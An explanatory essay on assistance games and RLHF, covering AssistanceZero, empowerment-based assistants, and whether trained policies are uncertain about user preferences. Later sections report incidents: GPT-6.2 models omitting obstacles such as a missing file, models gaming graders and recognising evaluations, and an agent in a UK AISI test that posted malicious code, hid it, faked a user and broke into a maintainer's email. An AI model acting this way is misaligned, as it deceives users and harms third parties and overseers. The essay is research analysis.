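A version of AssistanceZero without memory contributed nothing. The tree search was useful mainly for training, since the trained network built as much of the house using only its policy output as it did with search.

### Eight models of a human builder

The assistant learns from a simulated human, so it matters how closely the simulation resembles real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and used the recordings to compare eight models of human behavior. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player assisted. Two models used reinforcement learning to build houses as well as they could, and one of these approximated the noisy-rational model from psychology. Three imitated the recordings.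 The other three used a method called piKL, which combines imitation with tree search to choose actions that are both typical of people and useful for finishing the house.

| Human model | Loss when predicting people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, sessions alone | 2.11 | 30% |
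| Imitation, sessions with an assistant | 2.13 | 40% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, sessions alone | 2.18 | 66% |
| piKL, sessions with an assistant | 2.25 | 74% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

A loss of 1.98 means the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 14%, while the noisy-rational model typically gave it about one in 200,000. Most reward models assume that people are noisily rational, and that assumption failed badly here, although a choice among thousands of building moves is much harder to predict than a choice between two answers. The imitation models predicted single actions best, but their small mistakes accumulated and they built too slowly.

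The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. The piKL models produced the best assistants, and the two models that relied on reinforcement learning alone produced the worst. For the rest of the work, the researchers used the piKL model trained on all the sessions.

### Results with people, and a missing comparison

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues built assistants using the first stages of chatbot training. They trained a network that couldn't see the blueprint to predict the human's actions in 10,000 simulated games, much as a coding assistant predicts the next line. They then fine-tuned it to imitate the expert assistant in the recordings. Working with the simulated human, this imitation assistant built about 3% of the house. The AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% and reduced the number of actions the human took from 245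 to 179.

Sixteen people each practiced building a house once, then built it again alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation assistant at 1.7, and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

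The imitation assistant is a weak baseline, however, because it learned from only nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero could train in simulation with the true reward. The shortage of examples may account for some of the gap. Careless tuning is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the imitation assistant.

The study also has no full RLHF baseline, so it doesn't show that solving the game beats learning a reward and then optimising it. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF for chatbots compares single replies, and the equivalent here would be comparing single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movement, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. They add that imitation alone often does nearly as well as RLHF in language models. But people could have compared longer stretches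 of building, as they compared clips of behaviour in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, and a reward model trained that way would have been a fairer baseline.

AssistanceZero also did not have to learn what makes an outcome good. The researchers told it that the goal was an arrangement of blocks and that the reward was progress towards that arrangement. The network learned a belief over goals, not a reward function. Its human partners could see the whole blueprint, so they never had to work out what they wanted. AssistanceZero therefore deals with several parts of Russell's proposal: updating a belief with a reasonable amount of computation, modelling the human, and acting while unsure. It does not address the first part, a wide enough space of reward functions, which is where reward models are strongest.

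### A plan for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to apply the same approach to chatbots. Each message would be an action, and the conversation so far would be the state. The hidden θ would be a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. A language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real conversations, would play a person who wants that task done. At the end, another language model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could instead be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass.

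Rewarding the assistant for the whole conversation would give it a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive. If it persuaded the simulated user that faulty code worked, the code would still fail the hidden tests. Raters who see only part of what a system does can't provide this protection.

Parts of the plan already exist in REVOIR and in M R and colleagues' training with simulated users. The general version would still need a language model to judge open-ended tasks, and the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's errors, as in ordinary RLHF. The judge would have an advantage over an ordinary rater because it would know what the user had wanted from the start. But the collection of tasks would serve as the prior and the simulated user as the human model, so mistakes in either would also affect the assistant.

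### How well any algorithm can do

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it comes to the best possible result. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, gives the first such guarantees for a simpler, repeated game. In each round, the human sees θ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The researchers compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds.

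The number of such pairs grows very quickly. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5^15, or about 30 billion. The researchers simplify the problem by noticing that once the assistant's responses are fixed, the human can pick the action that leads to the best result. The assistant's policy is then like a menu with one response for each human action, and adding responses helps less and less as the menu grows.

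Suppose a robot cook has two buttons, and its owner has six equally common moods. Soup suits moods 1 to 4, curry suits 1, 2 and 5, and salad suits 3, 4 and 6. Assigning curry and salad to the buttons satisfies every mood. A method that picks the best single dish first would choose soup, for four moods, and then curry or salad, which adds one more, so it satisfies five of the six.

When the buttons are interchangeable, each choice this simple method makes closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best menu, where k is the number of buttons. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap remains. This bound is 25% for two buttons and 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. The method therefore always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best result. In the full game, the human's actions have good and bad effects of their own, so the researchers use a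 more elaborate algorithm with the same 63% guarantee.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless RP = NP. That equality would mean every problem whose answers are quick to check has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

The human and the assistant also have to reach this level while learning separately. The researchers solve this by having the human change strategy rarely and the assistant adapt quickly to each change. The total shortfall from the 63% level then grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new strategy, the total grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

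The 63% guarantee is for the worst case, and a trained network may do much better in games that people care about. The guarantee requires the human to follow a particular learning algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after every round, though an assistant serving a real person often would not see it. Preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, so the result doesn't cover assistants that influence what people want. The analysis also allows only one exchange per round and doesn't address long interactions with a fixed goal, such as building a house.

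### Helping without inferring a reward

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that an assistant should increase the human's ability to control the environment, which they call empowerment, rather than infer the human's goal. They argue that inferring a goal is hard when there are many candidates or nobody can list them.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure empowerment by how much a person's current action reveals about the future. For an action a taken in state s, and a later state s⁺, this is the mutual information

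I(a; s⁺ | s) = average of log[P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)].

Suppose a person is equally likely to turn left or right in a corridor, but the door on the right is locked, so she ends up in the same room either way. The mutual information between her action and the room she ends up in is 0. If the assistant unlocks the door, the two actions lead to different rooms and the mutual information rises to 1 bit, so the assistant can increase it without knowing which room she prefers.

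The 2020 method estimated empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the results varied. This works poorly in complicated environments. Myers and colleagues instead train networks to recognise which future states are likely to follow from the present one, both with and without knowing the human's action. The difference between the two estimates is the reward for the assistant, which learns by ordinary reinforcement learning.

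They also prove that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the square root of empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward, so high empowerment guarantees some reward. The theorem assumes that people are noisily rational, that they can reach any state, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Because the reward is averaged over those goals, the theorem guarantees little for a person with a particular goal.

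In one test, the assistant moved blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as the 2020 one. With more, it did much better than both the 2020 method and methods that tried to infer the person's goal or reward. The researchers then tested the new method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare meals together, and paired it with a network trained on human play.

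| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player has different advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Ring-shaped | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the cramped kitchen, inferring a reward worked worse than acting at random, so a bad guess about what someone wants can be worse than no guess. But these tests involved no real people. Unlike AssistanceZero, the reward inference they used also didn't maintain a belief over possible goals, so the results don't show that empowerment would beat a well-solved assistance game.

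Myers and colleagues point out that empowerment can conflict with what people want. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't prevent them from having the child. Someone who locks away her phone to finish an essay doesn't want a helpful robot to unlock the drawer. Myers and colleagues add that someone has to decide whose influence the assistant should increase, and that reversing one sign in the objective would produce a system that reduces people's influence, which a politician could use against opponents.

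Empowerment is also a fixed objective, so an assistant that maximises it has no uncertainty about its goal that people could resolve. The formula doesn't distinguish between obeying a person and reliably doing the reverse. Suppose Alice asks for apple or cherry pie equally often. The mutual information between her request and the pie she gets is one bit whether the robot always bakes the pie she asks for or always bakes the other one. Alice could learn to ask for cherry when she wants apple, but the mutual information alone gives the robot no reason to make this unnecessary.

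## Whether the trained assistant is itself uncertain

In an assistance game, the machine that acts is itself unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to ask, wait or let people switch it off. In RLHF, any uncertainty about preferences is in the reward model, but people interact with the policy, which was trained to score highly on that model. Better estimates of the reward model's uncertainty therefore do not make the policy uncertain about what people want.

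### What the reward passes on

Suppose every reward model in an ensemble gives one answer a score of 1. Half of them give a second answer 3 and the rest give it −1, so its average is also 1. Training on the average raises the probability of both answers by the same factor, exp(1/β), so the trained policy does not reflect the disagreement about the second answer. A variance penalty would make that answer less common, but the policy still would not learn that the answer may be harmful or that a person could determine whether it is.

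A policy's randomness does not measure its uncertainty about what the user wants. A chatbot may give one answer 60% of the time and another 40% because the KL penalty kept it from moving further from the reference model, or because the answers are equally good. Neither explanation implies that it is 60% confident the user wants the first answer.

Alex Turner, a researcher who spent two summers at Russell's centre in Berkeley, argues that it is a mistake to think of a reward as the policy's goal at all. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update after each action is

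change in weights = η × reward × (direction that makes the action more likely).

The reward only sets the size of the step. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, the log odds of asking a question instead of guessing, and currently asks half the time. With a learning rate η of 0.1, a question that earns a reward of 1 raises the chance of asking to 51%. A reward of 10 raises it to 62%. This calculation doesn't copy the reward function into the network, let alone a distribution over reward functions. The policy may still come to pursue high scores, depending on how the accumulated steps change the network.

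### Many programs that fit the same training

Rohin Shah makes the more general objection. He thinks assistance games are a good framework, and would be keen to work on them if advanced AI were going to come from explicit planning or search algorithms. But in deep learning, training itself searches for a program that performs well, and the intelligence ends up in the program it finds. For Russell's kind of safety, that learned program has to keep track of what people might want and narrow it down by watching them. Engineers only constrain what the program does on the training inputs, and many different programs behave identically there.

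Suppose a booking assistant must either ask or act in each of 20 kinds of situation, and training covers 15 of them. Even if training determines the right choice in all 15, 32 (2⁵) rules fit perfectly and differ only in the other five. Three programs for the earlier restaurant example show why these differences could matter.

| Situation | Weighs what the user might want | Asks whenever the request names no restaurant | Does whatever raters score highly |
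|---|---|---|---|
| Training request with two possible restaurants | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Same request, but past bookings make the answer obvious | Books | Asks | Depends on raters' taste for questions |
| Booking fails and the user can't see it | Reports the failure | Has no rule for this | May report success |

The best reply to Shah is that training favours some of these programs over others. A pretrained language model has already learned from much text in which people check what others mean. If training covers enough different users and tasks, tracking what each user wants may also be simpler than memorising hundreds of habits. But this is a hope about which programs networks tend to learn. Solving an assistance game in training doesn't guarantee a program that tracks what each user wants, because the game also constrains behaviour only on the inputs that come up.

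Engineers can avoid the objection by keeping the belief outside the policy, where they can read it. REVOIR does this with its list of possible intents, and AssistanceZero does it when its tree search uses the predicted blueprint. But AssistanceZero's network built just as much of the house without the search. In that case, its policy output determines each action directly, and the predicted blueprint affects the action only through whatever the two outputs share inside the network.

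### Are assistance games still relevant?

Shah divides the problem of building safe AI into two parts: deciding what a system should do, and getting it to do that. Assistance games address the first part by describing a machine that behaves like an assistant instead of pursuing a goal of its own. Deep learning is a way to address the second. Since the two parts are mostly independent, Shah sees no obstacle to using deep learning to solve assistance games, and he and colleagues at Russell's centre have done so. He thinks the second part is more urgent and works mainly on that.

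He set this out in an online exchange when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Someone had written that Russell's programme was now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, and had cited Shah and Turner. Daniel Filan objected that the citations did not support the claim. Shah had summarised a paper that used deep networks in an assistance game (the fruit-collecting experiments of Woodward and colleagues). Shah had also written that Russell's proposal would require a shift in how the whole field works. Filan replied that the same was true in 2016 of building chatbots by predicting text, yet research on language models was clearly relevant to deep learning.

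Shah agreed with Filan and described himself as only mildly against further work on assistance games. He added that the shift had partly happened. Russell had been objecting to reward functions that people write by hand, and RLHF replaced those. Russell's centre did much of the early work on RLHF. Shah also counts it as a success for the theory's predictions that ChatGPT and its competitors are assistants, though he doubts that research on assistance games did much to cause this. When Filan asked Turner directly, Turner replied, with moderate confidence, that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. Filan still disagrees and thinks deep learning can handle them as well as it handles anything else.

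AssistanceZero has since confirmed Filan's view that it can be done, at least in a game with a simulated human and a known kind of goal. It doesn't resolve Shah's worry about what the network does in other settings.

Turner doubts Russell's approach partly because so many things have to go right. The prior, the model of human mistakes and the model of people's beliefs must all be good enough. The machine must also identify the person whose preferences it is learning, and its designers can't point to that person inside a model of the world that the machine has yet to build. He compares this with a machine that estimates how highly a particular person would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest estimate. He expects errors in these estimates to be much less likely to make the machine act against people. That seems plausible when the machine chooses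 among a few ordinary actions, but the experiments on over-optimisation suggest that when it chooses among thousands, its estimate for the top-rated action will often be wrong.

### Russell on language models

Russell's own complaint about language models concerns an earlier stage of their training, in which they learn to imitate people. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) argued that this makes them in one respect worse than machines with a fixed objective. People have goals, and the simplest way to imitate a system that pursues goals is often to reproduce the mechanism that generates its behaviour. The imitator is therefore likely to acquire goals too, and it will pursue them for itself instead of helping people achieve them. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it, a goal that is normal for a human but deviant for a machine.

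The problem is greatest for what Russell calls indexical goals, whose meaning depends on who has them, such as the wish for coffee in Hadfield-Menell's example. An assistance game ties the reward to the right person from the start, whereas imitation does so only by luck or through later training.

The argument shows a risk more than a likely outcome. Pretraining text comes from millions of people with conflicting aims, so a network that predicts it well has to represent many goals and infer from context which one applies. That is closer to a model of other people's preferences than to a single goal of the network's own, and it could be useful for building an assistant. By 2026 developers also followed imitation with long stages of reinforcement learning on checked results and rubrics. This training may weaken imitated goals, but it brings back the fixed objective that Russell originally objected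 to.

Russell also objects to training a black box first and then trying to make it safe, which he compares to making an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. He would rather use methods such as probabilistic programming to build systems from parts that people understand, so that the systems are safe because of how they are built. In effect, he accepts Shah's premise about learned programs and concludes that the field should use something else. He conceded in 2024 that assistance-game systems were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. The most capable one so far, which he helped create, relies on a deep network.

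His more recent comments are consistent with this. Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, list incentives for deception among the key drawbacks of RLHF. The Information quotes his response to OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, which tests had shown to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned: "I think it's about time." He also repeated his run-time requirement when, according to InternetUA, he called it a mistake to treat alignment as a one-off process after which people can leave a system to work by itself.

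### Goals that generalise wrongly

Experiments confirm that a network can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding monsters as skillfully as before. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the failure less common.

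Improving the reward function would not have helped, because it was already correct. A perfect posterior over reward functions would not have helped either, unless someone had used it to find levels where reaching the coin and reaching the end required different actions. The agent itself had no uncertainty about which of these two goals people intended. An agent that was uncertain in Russell's sense would have considered both goals and detected that they now conflicted.

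Shah and colleagues at DeepMind ran a test closer to the subject of assistants, also in 2022. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, so the model had to ask for their values before answering. It handled new expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when an expression had none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?". The examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something before answering", and the model's behaviour followed the second rule. The model learned from examples in its prompt and its weights did not change, but the ambiguity would be the same in ordinary training. An assistant that asks questions is therefore not necessarily uncertain.

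### Evidence from current models

In November 2026, OpenAI tested a related behaviour in its GPT-6.2 models, whether they tell people about obstacles to their work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file.

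Suppose a user asks for a report based on this year's sales file, which is missing, so the agent uses last year's. There is a 70% chance that she would be happy with the substitution, making the report worth 1. If she wouldn't be and the agent says nothing, she relies on the wrong figures and loses 2. Saying nothing is therefore worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on average. If the agent mentions the substitution, she can discard a report she doesn't want, which is worth 0, but reading the note reduces her reward by 0.05 in either case. Mentioning it is worth 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 on average, so an assistant that shared her reward and was unsure of her preferences would tell her.

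The omissions are thus evidence against that kind of uncertainty, though they don't prove a wish to deceive, because a model that lost track of the missing file would behave the same way. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can evidently report obstacles but often don't unless told to, even though the user needs the information either way.

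The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar impression from using the stronger model. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he writes that it can solve extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one person's judgement, supported by mostly negative reactions from other users, though we would expect this combination if training had selected for high scores.

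Paul Christiano, whose 2017 paper launched modern RLHF, gave a much broader warning that month in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he means that AI systems pursue goals and people can no longer stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a temporary band-aid and explained the risk by saying that training rewards a system for a high score instead of teaching it to help, and that systems are learning to game the grading.

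Christiano's main example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done. According to Field, it also created a fake user to argue that the change was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

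In the off-switch game, a person's refusal is evidence that the action is bad. This agent acted as if the refusal were one more obstacle. The maintainer had not set the task, so a machine serving only the person who set it might learn little about its goal from the refusal. But Russell's machine is supposed to count everyone's preferences, and hardly anyone wants a stranger to hack their email. The incident shows that a capable model can behave this way, but not how common such behaviour is.

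The forecast is an expert's judgement and is based on much more than RLHF. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing exploitable rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

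OpenAI's published aims have meanwhile moved closer to Russell's. The company's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. Instructions are usually the clearest evidence of what people value, but they are only evidence, much as a written reward function is evidence about the intended one in inverse reward design. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Spec on using conversations, memories and other context as further evidence. As a limit on such inference, it also reports that a model should not adopt a viewpoint merely because it expects the user to like it.

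*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and summarises OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can, and ask or offer a safer alternative where it needs to. If the user might regret a request, such as one to send an angry email, the model should say so. OpenAI warns equally against a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

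The Spec and the assistance game still differ on how an assistant should act on its predictions about a user. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that a user will decide tomorrow not to send the email. In the basic game, it should act on that belief once asking is no longer worth the trouble. OpenAI does not want the model to treat a predicted decision as one the user has already made. This partly protects people from the fully updated machine that Yudkowsky describes, because their authority no longer depends on the machine having something left to learn.

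OpenAI handles shutdown in the same way. Mowshowitz reports that the model must support oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down. OpenAI requires this directly rather than deriving it from the model's doubt about its goal. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own initiative. Russell's first principle gives the machine almost exactly that goal. OpenAI's models are supposed to follow a chain of command, in which the company sets limits, developers direct applications within those limits, and users direct the work.

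The Spec describes what OpenAI wants from the learned program, so it belongs to the half of Shah's division about what a system should do. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The company is exploring new training methods to close the gap but has not yet published the results. The omissions in the GPT-6.2 tests, less than three weeks after the update, are one measure of how large the gap still is.

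### How uncertainty in a policy would show

A fixed habit can imitate uncertainty, so useful tests look for situations where the two would lead to different behaviour. One test is to vary the penalty for asking a question or making a mistake and see when the assistant stops asking. In the earlier restaurant example, an assistant that stops once the penalty for a question exceeds 0.1 is acting as if it were 90% confident of its guess. If it is responding to uncertainty, it should accept a penalty of up to 0.2 when a wrong booking would lose the user a deposit, but only up to 0.02 when the user could easily correct the mistake. If it stops at 0.1 every time, it is following a fixed habit. The Gemma model that Berant and colleagues trained passed a simple version of this test, since it responded sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training. There is less reason to think that the ordinary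 reasoning models that asked fewer questions when they thought for longer are themselves uncertain.

How an assistant uses the answer also helps show whether it is uncertain. Suppose 10% of people avoid all dairy products and a third of the rest drink their coffee black. If a user refuses milk in her coffee, the chance that she avoids dairy rises from 10% to 25%. An assistant with a belief about her preferences should then check before ordering her a cheese pizza, but should not assume that she can't eat it. An assistant with only a rule about coffee would change just her coffee order.

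Obedience to an off switch is a poor test of whether a model is uncertain about what people want. A robot in Russell's off-switch game should defer less as it becomes more certain. A model that accepts shutdown from any authorised person, however confident it is, may be safer and would satisfy OpenAI's requirement. But it would be following a rule, so its obedience would not show whether it was uncertain.

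All these tests are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) records that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test of its clarifying questions could ask excellent ones during the test but guess instead of asking in ordinary use.

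Researchers would therefore also need to look inside the network. They could search for a pattern of activity that is strong when a request has several plausible meanings and weak when it has one, and then raise or lower it artificially. If the pattern represents uncertainty that the policy acts on, raising it should make the model ask more questions and avoid steps that are hard to undo, including on tasks unlike those used to find it. If the model's behavior doesn't change, the network contains information about how ambiguous the request is, but the policy isn't using it to choose actions.
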